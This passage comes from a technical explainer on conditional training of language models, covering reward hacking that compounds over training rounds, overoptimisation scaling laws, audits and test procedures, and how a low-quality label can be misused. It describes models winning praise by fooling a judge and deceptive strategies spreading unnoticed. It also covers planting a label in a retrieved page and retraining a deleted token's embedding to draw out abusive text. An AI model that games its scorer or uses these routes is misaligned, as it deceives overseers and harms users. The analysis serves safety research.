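| Perplexity of the outputs in the toxicity test (lower means more fluent) | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts, after training for positive text | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
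| Positive continuations of positive prompts, after training for negative text | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

These toxicity and sentiment results come from the same scorer that supplied the training rewards. Human raters agreed that Quark improved on GPT-2, choosing Quark's text as less toxic in 21% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO on the main set of prompts, they chose each 12% of the time. The human ratings therefore did not confirm Quark's lead over PPO in the first row, although raters favored Quark by 15% to 8% on the story-writing prompts.

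To reduce repetition, Quark used the share of word sequences that did not recur as the reward. This cut the rate of repeated two-token sequences from 69% to 40%. Unlikelihood training against repeated tokens cut it to 24%, and the two methods together cut it to 19%. Human ratings of overall quality rose from 1.96 to 2.77 with Quark, 3.00 with unlikelihood training and 3.87 with both.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When the original model wrote all the new texts, the chance of a toxic output was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method, so most of the last improvement came from the model building on its own outputs. Training only on the top band lowered the chance to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Keeping the lower bands in training preserved variety. Removing the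 KL penalty made almost no difference to toxicity, which suggests that the penalty did little to constrain the model at its default strength.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop but rewrote the instruction to match the model's output instead of adding a token. Averaged over twelve reasoning tasks, this method beat PPO by 11.2% and imitation of only the correct answers by 32.6%. The scorer was a script that checked the final answers, so it had few of a reward model's weaknesses.

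### Written feedback as the label

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (September 2025), Luo, Liu and colleagues replaced the reward token with a written comment. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. Unlike the critiques that Cui and colleagues later used in pretraining, these comments concern the model's own answers.

They started with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and used OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model as the judge. In the offline stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers dropped questions where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the rest. The judge commented on both, and the model trained on each answer with its comment placed before the question. In the online stage, the researchers drew a favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear", from a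 stored collection and asked the model for an answer that matched it. The judge then wrote a fresh comment on each answer, and the model trained on the answer with that fresh comment.

Luo and colleagues compared this with rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, and with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question and favours those with above-average scores.

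| Training | Average of five mathematics tests | Average of three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Written feedback, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Written feedback, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The online stage accounts for most of the gain in mathematics. The final scores are best treated as a tie with the strongest GRPO results, because changing the number of questions the model answered between updates moved the method's mathematics average from 35.3 to 38.7.

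Combining such a loop directly with GRPO may be difficult. GRPO and PPO compare an output's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it, but after relabelling, the two probabilities are conditioned on different labels. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) found that this mismatch made training unstable for game-playing agents, and removed the relabelling.

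### Does written feedback prevent reward hacking?

Luo and colleagues claim that their method avoids the risk of reward hacking, or earning a high score through exploits. They cite as evidence that the judge scored GRPO's answers higher than the feedback-trained model's, though the two were about equally accurate. GRPO does seem to have optimized more strongly for the judge's score. But the judge also scored reasoning and clarity, so GRPO's answers may have deserved some of the extra score, and their accuracy did not suffer.

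The researchers' own mathematics also counts against the claim. They show that requesting any single label, including praise, amounts to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. An answer that wins praise by fooling the judge becomes more probable in the same way a good answer does. Writing the label in words gives the model more information about what the judge thought, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

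The experiment also gave the judge the correct final answer in its prompt, so the judge was unlikely to accept a wrong one. Most written feedback outside mathematics is given without a reference answer. Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering, but they used correctness to choose the offline examples and numerical scores to pick out the favourable comments.

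None of their ablations used a judge with a systematic error. They varied the batch size, the loss, the dataset, the variety of requested comments and the style of feedback. In the closest test, they replaced the reviewer's comments with vaguer ones in the style of an ordinary user, which lowered the mathematics average from 35.3 to 32.8. The method therefore tolerates some vagueness, but this test doesn't show how it handles a judge that reliably praises a particular flaw. In their survey of the field, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones, and that errors may grow when the same model writes and judges.

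Luo and colleagues found that when the requested comments included praise for conciseness, answers became shorter as training went on and the loss became unstable. They think short answers earned praise for being concise, which taught the model to write even shorter ones. When they removed comments about length, answers grew longer instead. Conciseness is a virtue, and the judge may have been right about each answer, but repeated selection still made the answers too short.

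### How exploits grow over rounds

The invented case from the previous section, where exploits start at 0.5% of outputs, shows how quickly this can happen. Each request for the top label multiplies the odds of an exploit by 18, because an exploit has a 90% chance of earning that label and an honest output has a 5% chance. If each round's outputs become the next round's base distribution, the odds rise from about 0.005 to 0.09, then 1.6, then 29. The first row below gives these odds as shares of outputs. The other rows show what happens when outputs from the original base distribution are mixed in each round. Marks suggested that these make up 50% of the mix.

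| Share of original data in each new round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 62% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 45% | 84% | 94% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 19% | 30% | 52% |
| 95% | 8.3% | 14% | 18% | 23% |

Making half the training data original delays the growth of exploits by about a round and barely changes their final frequency. Exploits stay rare only if nearly all the data is original, which leaves the loop few of the model's own outputs to improve with.

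There is also a general result behind the first row. After n rounds, an output's probability is proportional to

p(y | x) × p(r | x, y)ⁿ.

Reinforcement learning gives the same distribution if its reward is log p(r | x, y) and its KL penalty has strength β = 1/n. One round corresponds to β = 1 and ten rounds to β = 0.1. Repeating the cycle therefore gradually turns conditioning into maximisation, even though each round alone is a conservative update. Russo's guarantees also cover only one round at a time, because they compare the new model with the model that produced its data, which after the first round is no longer the original.

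The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The model learns the conditioning rule perfectly and finds no new exploits.
- Nobody removes exploits or corrects the scorer between rounds.
- The chances of 90% and 5% stay the same. If honest answers improved until they earned the label 30% of the time in the second round and 60% in the third, exploits would reach only 21% and then 29%.
- Each round selects afresh. If the scorer always gave the same text the same label and the cut-off never moved, every output of an ideal model would already have the top label after one round. Exploits would then stay at 8.3%.

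The last assumption usually doesn't hold in real loops, because they keep selecting among outputs. Scorers can be noisy, and the model writes new variations, some of which fail. Quark also sorts its pool again after every round, so the cut-off for the top band rises as the outputs improve.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Marks argued in 2022 that new behaviour should appear slowly in this kind of loop. When a model first finds a deceptive strategy that earns a high reward, the strategy is still rare in the data, and the model imitates what is common among high-scoring attempts. The strategy may take many rounds to become common, and people could use that time to prevent its spread by giving it negative feedback.

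His earlier example, with a record of 10,000 attempts and a request for the top 5%, shows how much time there might be to catch exploits. If exploits always outscore honest attempts, the expected number in the record goes from 1 to 20, 400 and then 8,000 over three generations, where a generation is the time new attempts take to replace the whole record. Someone who checks 100 random attempts per generation has an 18% chance of seeing an exploit when there are 20, and a 98% chance when there are 400, one generation before exploits make up most of the record. Someone who checks every generation and recognises an exploit on sight can therefore catch the growth in time, but a developer who only checks the finished model will be too late.

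A commenter objected that the change could be much faster. A capable model may learn how its environment works, and a single success could then be enough for it to plan to use the exploit again. It could even learn of an exploit by reading about it, without ever trying it. Marks replied that the model is trained to behave like past attempts with the requested score, and has no reason to plan for the score itself. His reply holds if the model has learned that the label means "attempts like these", but not if it has learned that the label means "an agent trying to score highly".

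Marks also acknowledged that bad behaviour could appear suddenly, either because it differs only slightly from good behaviour or because a prompt is unfamiliar. The people giving feedback also have to recognise the problem, which is hardest with deception because successful deception looks like good work.

None of the experiments in this section counted exploits from round to round. Lu and colleagues tracked scores from the classifier they trained on, Luo and colleagues tracked accuracy and the judge's scores, and Zheng and colleagues used the tasks' own rewards. The shrinking answers come closest to a direct observation. Marks proposed some suitable tests. In one, a simulated robot should water tomatoes but can score highly by putting a bucket on its head, and the experimenter would record whether the trick appears suddenly or spreads gradually. He also suggested repeating a well-known text-summarising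 experiment, using a reward model that is never updated, to see how soon the summaries get worse while their scores rise. For a language model, the developer could plant a flaw in the scorer, count the outputs that use it after every round, and compare the growth with the odds calculation.

### Safeguards between rounds

Correcting the scorer addresses the cause of the growth. Suppose exploits make up 8.3% of outputs after the first round, and honest outputs earn the top label 5% of the time. If the developer then discovers the exploit and changes the scorer so that exploits earn the top label only 1% of the time, the next request for that label divides the odds of an exploit by five, and the share falls to 1.8%. If the correction only brings the exploits' rate down to 5%, the share stays at 8.3%. The developer also has to rescore the old data, because a pool like Quark's keeps earlier outputs,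 and any exploits still stored under the top label will keep training the model to associate exploits with that label.

Thoroughly auditing the top-label outputs before reusing them also addresses the cause. In the example, if an audit removes 80% of the exploits each round, the odds of an exploit still grow by a factor of 3.6 per round, and exploits make up 8.3%, 25% and 54% of the outputs in the first three rounds. The audit must remove more than 17 of every 18 exploits, about 94%, for the share to fall. It also needs a measure independent of the original scorer, which has already approved most of these outputs. Auditing works best when combined with correcting the scorer, because the exploits that auditors find show what to correct.

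Other safeguards limit how far or how fast the model moves, without distinguishing exploits from honest improvements:

- Mixing in original data slows the growth, as the table shows.
- Requesting a wider percentile lowers the limit on how far exploits can multiply in each round.
- Running fewer rounds keeps the process closer to a single act of conditioning.
- A KL penalty against the original model can set a ceiling as well as slow the growth, but the ceiling may be high. Going from 0.5% to 97% exploits takes about 5 units of KL divergence for a whole answer, or 0.01 per token if the answer has 500 tokens. A penalty loose enough to allow much improvement in honest answers may allow this too.

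These limits are still useful because they give auditors more time. Marks hoped to tie the permitted rate of change to the reward model's error, so that the language model's abilities would never improve faster than the reward model's predictions of what people want. A developer could delay each new round until auditors had measured the reward model's error on the latest top-label outputs. The error on the original data would be a poor guide to the error on those outputs, since each round produces more of whatever the reward model scores incorrectly.

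## Measuring whether the label delivers what was wanted

A developer who requests a high label needs to know whether the answers get the requested score and whether they are good. Label adherence is how closely an answer's proxy score matches the requested one, and the developer can measure it by running the original scorer on the model's answers. This doesn't measure intended quality, because a scorer that gave high scores to exploits in the training data will, for the same reason, give high scores to similar exploits in testing. Finding those exploits requires a check that doesn't rely on the same scorer.

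*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of a model's explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The share rose because the model now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Adherence is still worth measuring, because comparing quality between labels is pointless if the labels don't affect the model's answers. But perfect adherence may be impossible, because noisy raters, unlike a fixed rule, won't always give the same text the same label twice. An ideally trained model's answers under a label have the same distribution as the training texts with that label, so the scorer should give that label to both equally often. A developer can estimate the highest adherence to expect by rescoring labelled texts held out from training.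 If the scorer gives the top label again to 70% of the texts that had it, and to 68% of the answers the model writes under it, the model has learned the label about as well as it could.

### Letting a stronger scorer stand in for the truth

Measuring intended quality usually takes human judgement, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and scored the language models' answers with the gold model.

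They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score mostly kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

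where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and so did more training comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

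Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Average quality then rises in a straight line with the proxy score, with slope

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and noise have equal variance, raising the proxy score by two points raises average quality by one. More noise shrinks this gain but never turns it into a loss. Ordinary noise may therefore explain why quality rises more slowly than the proxy score. If quality falls as the proxy score rises, that suggests a more serious problem, such as heavy-tailed errors or a scorer that fails on unusual answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall in their experiments to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

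The gold model and the proxies are both reward models, so they may share errors that the gold score can't reveal. The design also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, such as when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks right. The measured decline could therefore understate the real one.

The researchers did not test conditioned models, but they suggested a way to do so in a footnote. A developer would request different proxy scores from a Decision Transformer and measure the gold score it achieves for each one.

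### What later experiments added

Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall with different scorers and training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

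In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy score came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with newer models to find out how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove that, if quality is normally distributed among the possible answers, then

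average gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies to any way of choosing answers, including conditioning. Requesting the top 5% produces a divergence of about log 20, or 3.0, so it can't improve average quality by more than about 2.4 standard deviations, however good the scorer is.

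The data term grows very slowly. Even with p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 10%. In the experiments, the highest gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that result alone can't show which is correct. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies.

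Aouad and colleagues also tested exponential tilting, which gives the distribution an ideal conditioned model would follow under the exponential rule. But they produced this distribution by reweighting an ordinary model's answers, so the experiment does not measure any mistakes a conditioned model might make in learning its labels.

For code, a developer can use a second set of tests instead of a gold model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts an answer as a hack if it scores high on the tests used in training and low on a separate gold suite. Counting hacks reveals more than comparing averages, because a ten-point rise in the gold average could mean that every answer improved slightly, or that most improved a lot while one in ten became an exploit.

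There is much less evidence on conditioned models. No published experiment on a large language model appears to plot both the proxy score and an independent measure of quality against the requested label. Cui and colleagues published benchmark results for a 7.5-billion-parameter model at each of their five grades, which show how independent quality varies with the requested label, but they did not report how their judge would have scored the same answers.

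### A test procedure

A developer could produce both curves by extending the procedure for picking a label. In that procedure, the developer already collects answers to new prompts with each label and with no label, and scores them with both the original scorer and an independent measure. A full test adds these steps.

1. Use the same number of answers and the same sampling settings for every label, and don't tell the graders which label produced an answer.
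2. Plot the average proxy score and the independent measure against the requested label.
3. Draw the plot again for easy and hard prompts separately.
4. Read a sample of the top-label answers and look for exploits.
5. Measure how varied the answers are at each label and how far they have moved from the unlabelled ones.

Testing only the top label and one below it could be misleading, because quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selecting among sampled answers, in which quality could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

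The independent measure should catch errors that the scorer misses. A larger judge that uses the same rubric will probably miss the same ones. Tests that the scorer never ran are better, and so are experts who check facts instead of rating impressions. Wahi advises developers to state what their independent measure covers and to report its results separately from the proxy score. Subtracting one from the other can mislead because the difference depends on the units. For example, a scorer that gives every answer one point too many would show a gap even though it ranks the answers perfectly.

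Splitting the results by difficulty matters because honest answers to hard prompts rarely earn a high label, so the answers that do earn one are more likely to be exploits. The developer should judge difficulty from a separate batch of unlabelled answers. If the developer uses the same answers to judge difficulty and to measure the unlabelled result, prompts on which the model was just unlucky will be classed as hard, and even a label with no effect will seem to help on them.

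### Reading the answers and measuring their spread

Some exploits are obvious to anyone who reads them. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a heavily over-optimised model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. Its answer named no company and repeated variations on "ensure transparency and integrity". The answer received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

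The developer should read the answers on which the scorer and the independent measure disagree most, plus a random sample to estimate how common exploits are. Finding none among 100 random answers is only weak reassurance, since the true rate could still be about 3%.

Sorting failures by type can also show what a label has changed. Cui and colleagues did this for their code-trained model, which passed fewer of the short Python problems under "high" than under "medium-low". Programs that ran but gave wrong answers were slightly rarer under "high", at 28.5% against 31.6%. But programs that failed to load a library rose from 4.1% to 11.7%, and programs that used an undefined name rose from 0.8% to 4.5%. The "high" label therefore made programs more likely to crash, with little sign that it made their logic worse.

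A request can also raise average quality while making the answers more alike. The developer can check for this by drawing 20 answers per prompt and counting the prompts with at least one correct answer. If the average rises but this count falls, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve but less able to find unusual solutions.

To estimate the distance from the base distribution, the developer can run each labelled answer y through the same network with and without its label, and average

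log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x).

For an ideal model, this average can't exceed log(1/q), where q is the share of base answers to that prompt that the label covers. If the label covers 5%, the limit is 3.0. A result of 40 would mean that the model is doing more than selecting among answers it would have given anyway. However, small learning errors can also add up over a long answer. An error of 0.02 per token adds 10 over 500 tokens. The estimate also requires a model that saw some unlabelled text in training, because otherwise its behaviour without a label will be a poor reference.

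This distance helps decide which prompts to inspect first for exploits, but it is less useful for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach similar gold scores.

### Fair comparisons

An improvement over the unlabelled model doesn't prove that conditional training was worthwhile, because a simpler method might have done as well. One is to give an ordinary model the same prefixes, as Cui and colleagues did. Another is to train a model without labels on only the high-scoring text, keeping everything else the same. If that model does as well as the conditioned one, the low-scoring text and the labels added nothing that the test could detect.

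Best-of-n sampling with the same scorer needs no new training, so it is often the easiest comparison to run. For a fair comparison, the developer should choose n so that both methods reach the same average proxy score. If answers to a prompt are ranked by score, a request for the top 5% produces answers at the 97.5th percentile on average. The best of n answers has an average percentile of 100n / (n + 1), so n = 39 gives the same average rank.

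The risks still differ at that setting. Suppose 0.5% of base answers are exploits and the scorer always ranks them first. Best-of-n with 39 answers will select an exploit 18% of the time, because that is how often at least one appears. An ideal conditioned model asked for the top 5% will produce an exploit 10% of the time. The conditioned model is safer here and generates one answer per prompt instead of 39. Whether a real model keeps this advantage depends on how well it has learned the label, so the comparison needs an experiment.

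The unlabelled model can also help locate a fault. The developer draws 100 unlabelled answers to each prompt, sorts them by proxy score into the same bands as the labels, and grades some from each band with the independent measure. These grades approximate the curve an ideal conditioned model would follow. If quality falls in the top band here too, the fault is in the scorer. If it falls only when the developer requests the top label, the conditioned model has probably learned that label badly.

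### An example with five labels

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs. A judging model ranks the training answers to each prompt, and the developer divides them into five equal bands labelled 1 to 5. For each of 500 new prompts, the developer then samples one program at each label and one with no label, and runs tests on them that were hidden from the judging model.

| Requested label | Average proxy score out of 10 | Programs that pass the hidden tests |
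|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 43% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 22% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 35% |
| 3 | 6.0 | 51% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 49% |

The proxy score rises with each higher label, so the model is following its labels. The unlabelled results also match the average of the five labels, as they should when each label covers a fifth of the answers to every prompt. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would request label 5.

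The hidden tests favour label 4. The standard error of the difference between labels 4 and 5 is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 500 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side of the 9-point fall, or about 3 to 15 points. The fall is therefore probably real, but the developer has only a rough idea of its size. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 2,100 programs per label.

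The same calculation gives label 5 an advantage of roughly 0 to 12 points over no label, so the top label may not have helped. Label 4's advantage over no label is 9 to 21 points.

These intervals treat all the programs as independent. If the 500 programs at each label were ten attempts at each of 50 prompts, they would contain less information, because attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The developer should then calculate the difference in success rate between the labels for each prompt and base the interval on how much those differences vary across prompts.

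Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. The pass rate rises from 80% under label 4 to 84% under label 5 on the easy prompts, but falls from 36% to 14% on the hard ones. With 250 programs in each group, the gain on easy prompts could be due to chance, but the loss on hard prompts is at least 15 points. Exploits would produce this pattern, though a poorly learned label could too.

To find out which, the developer can run the hidden tests on the training programs labeled 4 and 5. If the label-5 programs also do worse than the label-4 programs, the judge has ranked them wrongly, and the developer should correct the judge, relabel the data and train again. If they do better, the judge may be sound and the model may need more examples or more training. Reading the failed programs from hard prompts would help in either case.

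Until then, the developer should request label 4 for every prompt. Requesting label 5 on easy prompts may bring no gain, and deciding which prompts are easy would add another source of error.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The 58% for label 4 is probably slightly too high, because the developer picked it as the best of five results. If all five labels had a true pass rate of 50% and each was tested on 500 programs, with results varying independently, the best result would average 52.6%. Under the same assumptions, the best of 50 written critiques would average about 55%.

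The same problem arises when developers use the test to choose anything else. When Cui and colleagues compared code written under different grades, they evaluated each grade at the training epoch where it scored best, so they used the test to choose both the grade and the epoch. This doesn't account for large differences between grades, but it makes small ones less reliable.

The developer should therefore use the selection set to choose the wording and the checkpoint as well as the label. That set may not need to be large. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes tuning the settings for inference-time optimisation on a small calibration sample with gold scores. The same approach would work for choosing a label, provided the calibration prompts include enough hard ones.

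### The experiments proposed in 2022

Marks proposed the tomato-watering and summarising tests mentioned earlier, along with others, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. Each test would compare conditioned agents with agents trained by other reinforcement-learning methods, including some trained with a KL penalty.

| Experiment | Known way to go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
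| Gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms | Wearing a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, or pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck | Whether the behaviour appears, how soon, and whether it spreads suddenly or gradually |
| Summarising text with a reward model that nobody updates | Summaries that score well but that people dislike | How soon human ratings fall while the reward rises |
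| The video game Q\*bert | A bug that gives unlimited points | Whether the agent finds the bug and how long it takes |

The Q\*bert test is meant to show whether conditioned agents are less likely to find strategies that require many changes at once. Marks also proposed longer training on the robot tasks from the Online Decision Transformer experiments and on an Atari game such as Breakout. This would test whether a conditioned agent can overtake other methods and eventually surpass human players, which matters because a safe method that never catches up would have limited use.

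Ordinary agents fail in these ways. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) lists earlier demonstrations in a tomato-watering gridworld, in Atari games where agents loop to collect a small reward repeatedly, and in text summarising, where people judged the over-optimised summaries to be worse. These demonstrations do not establish how a conditioned model would behave, and none of the later experiments described above ran Marks's tests on one, so the outcomes are best treated as unknown.

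The summarising test would be the most informative for language models, especially if a gold model also scored every summary. The researchers could then plot gold score against requested label after each round, which would also carry out the suggestion in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's footnote. Aouad and colleagues already have most of what a first version would need, though with general prompts instead of summaries: 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a gold model, and proxies of several sizes. Researchers would still need to label the answers with a proxy's scores, train a model on the labelled answers, and request each label in turn.

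## Who can set the label, and what the low label leaves in the model

A developer can test the label they plan to request, but other people may be able to request a different one. Conditional training teaches the model to write low-scoring text as well as recognise it, so anyone who can enter the low label can ask for insults or careless code just as the developer asks for good text.

### What the low label produces

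Korbak and colleagues told readers who asked about their 2023 pretraining paper that its models tended to write toxic text under the "bad" token, though not always, because the token covered about 95% of sentences. They had not systematically studied how the "good" and "bad" modes differed in capability, so it is unclear whether a model asked for "bad" text would also write worse code or make more factual mistakes.

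A low label is more dangerous if a malicious user can request it and it covers only a small share of the data. By the conditioning rule, a "bad" label that covers 95% of the data can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. If 1% of sentences are seriously abusive, requesting that label should produce them about 1.05% of the time, hardly more often than after ordinary pretraining. But if the developer gave the label only to the worst 5% of sentences, the same request could produce abuse 20% of the time.

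### Removing the label before release

One reader suggested deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the model's parameters just before release. Anyone who wanted the low mode would then have to rediscover the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. One of the researchers agreed and suggested also blocking the matching direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Another proposal was to corrupt the "bad" sentences in the training data so that the low mode would be useless. The researcher guessed that this would damage the "good" mode too, because the model learns about language from both kinds of text. None of these proposals came with test results.

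Deleting the "bad" token would stop casual use but leave nearly everything the model learned from the low-scoring text. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, the token's embedding is only 768 of 124 million parameters. Someone with the weights could freeze the rest of the network and train a new embedding until abusive text became likely. Someone without the weights could start the prompt with an abusive passage, since abusive sentences often follow one another in the training data. Korbak and colleagues used automated attacks to draw toxic text from their labelled models without the "bad" token.

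Blocking a direction could also stop some of these other prompts from working, if they put the network into the same internal state as the token does. But it might also damage unrelated behavior, because a network can use one direction for several purposes. Anyone with the weights could remove the block.

### Who can supply a label

A user can type any label that consists of ordinary text, such as a verbal grade, a number or a site name. Users could therefore request the top label even if the developer had chosen a lower one to avoid exploits. A label can also arrive in a document that nobody checked. If an assistant retrieves a web page that contains the line "Quality: low", the model may treat the line as a label for whatever it writes next, and an attacker could plant the line for this reason. A model that saw labels only at the start of texts during training may ignore one in the middle,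 but the developer would have to test this.

Reserved tokens give the developer more control. The developer can set up the software that converts text into tokens for the model so that text from users and documents never produces a reserved token, even if someone types its written name. The developer then inserts the chosen label separately, and can stop the model from writing the low token.

These protections work only while the developer runs the software. Someone who downloads open weights can enter any token, remove the block, or train the model further on the text that the low label previously marked.

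### When nobody supplies a label

A label can also be missing, perhaps because of a software fault or because a user doesn't know the model needs one. The model's behaviour then depends on which training texts had no label.

If every training text had a label, a prompt without one is unlike the training data, and output quality may drop, as it did for the models that Gao and colleagues trained only on text with site names. A model that learned to predict its labels may also write one itself. In the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, that label would usually be "bad" unless the software blocked it. If the developer left a random share of the training texts unlabelled, a prompt without a label should return the model to its base distribution, which includes harmful text.

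Labeling only the harmful text is safer. Suppose 1% of the text is harmful, and the scorer tags 90% of the harmful text and nothing else. About 0.1% of the untagged text is harmful, so an ideal model writes harmful text about 0.1% of the time when nobody supplies a label. But every tagged text is harmful, so requesting the tag produces harmful text every time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement with languages. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. When they trained it without labels, the model used Spanish in about 60% of its answers to other questions. They then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish answers and left the French ones unmarked. The resulting model reliably answered in French when it received no instruction.

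### Using the tag as a warning

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also tagged only harmful text, but they used the tag to detect harmful continuations. They scored web text for safety and inserted a reserved tag at random positions in the unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. An ideal model would therefore give the tag a probability of about 5% times the chance that the passage is harmful. If that chance is 40%, the tag's probability at the next position is about 2%.

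Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this probability at every step:

1. Extend several candidate continuations by one token each, trying the likeliest tokens.
2. Work out how likely the tag would be to come next in each candidate.
3. Discard the half of the candidates where the tag is most likely.
4. Keep the most probable of the rest and repeat.

The method compares candidates only with each other, so some will survive even if all of them are harmful.

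Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They also had a language model rewrite unsafe training texts to explain the context and risks, and they added refusal examples and texts that teach moral lessons to the training data. After pretraining, they gave every model instruction training that included safety examples, and nearly all attacks then failed. They next fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics and attacked them again.

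| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With the harmfulness tag added as well | about 8% |

The tag produced the largest drop in the table. When the researchers introduced it only in instruction training, about 30% of attacks succeeded. They conclude that tagging has to begin in pretraining. But they describe that model's pretraining as standard, so the model probably also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons, and it would have seen much less tagged text. So the gap between 30% and 8% can't all be due to timing.

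The attacks were collections of harmful requests that did not contain the tag, so these figures don't measure what someone could obtain by inserting it. Maini and colleagues released their model openly, so users can enter the tag themselves or switch off Safe Beam Search.

### Keeping harmful text or filtering it out

Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made their models easier to attack. They suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any.

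Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) tested a related idea by adding toxic text to pretraining data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus 4chan posts making up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the models became better at recognising toxic text. Simple classifiers using the models' activations also separated toxic from harmless text more accurately.

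The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which shifts activations along a chosen direction while the model generates text. Steering is similar to the proposal to block the direction of the "bad" token, so the results give some idea of how well blocking might work. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means more damage to the model.

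| Training and control | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no control | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan, no control | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
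| Toxicity labels written as sentences | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

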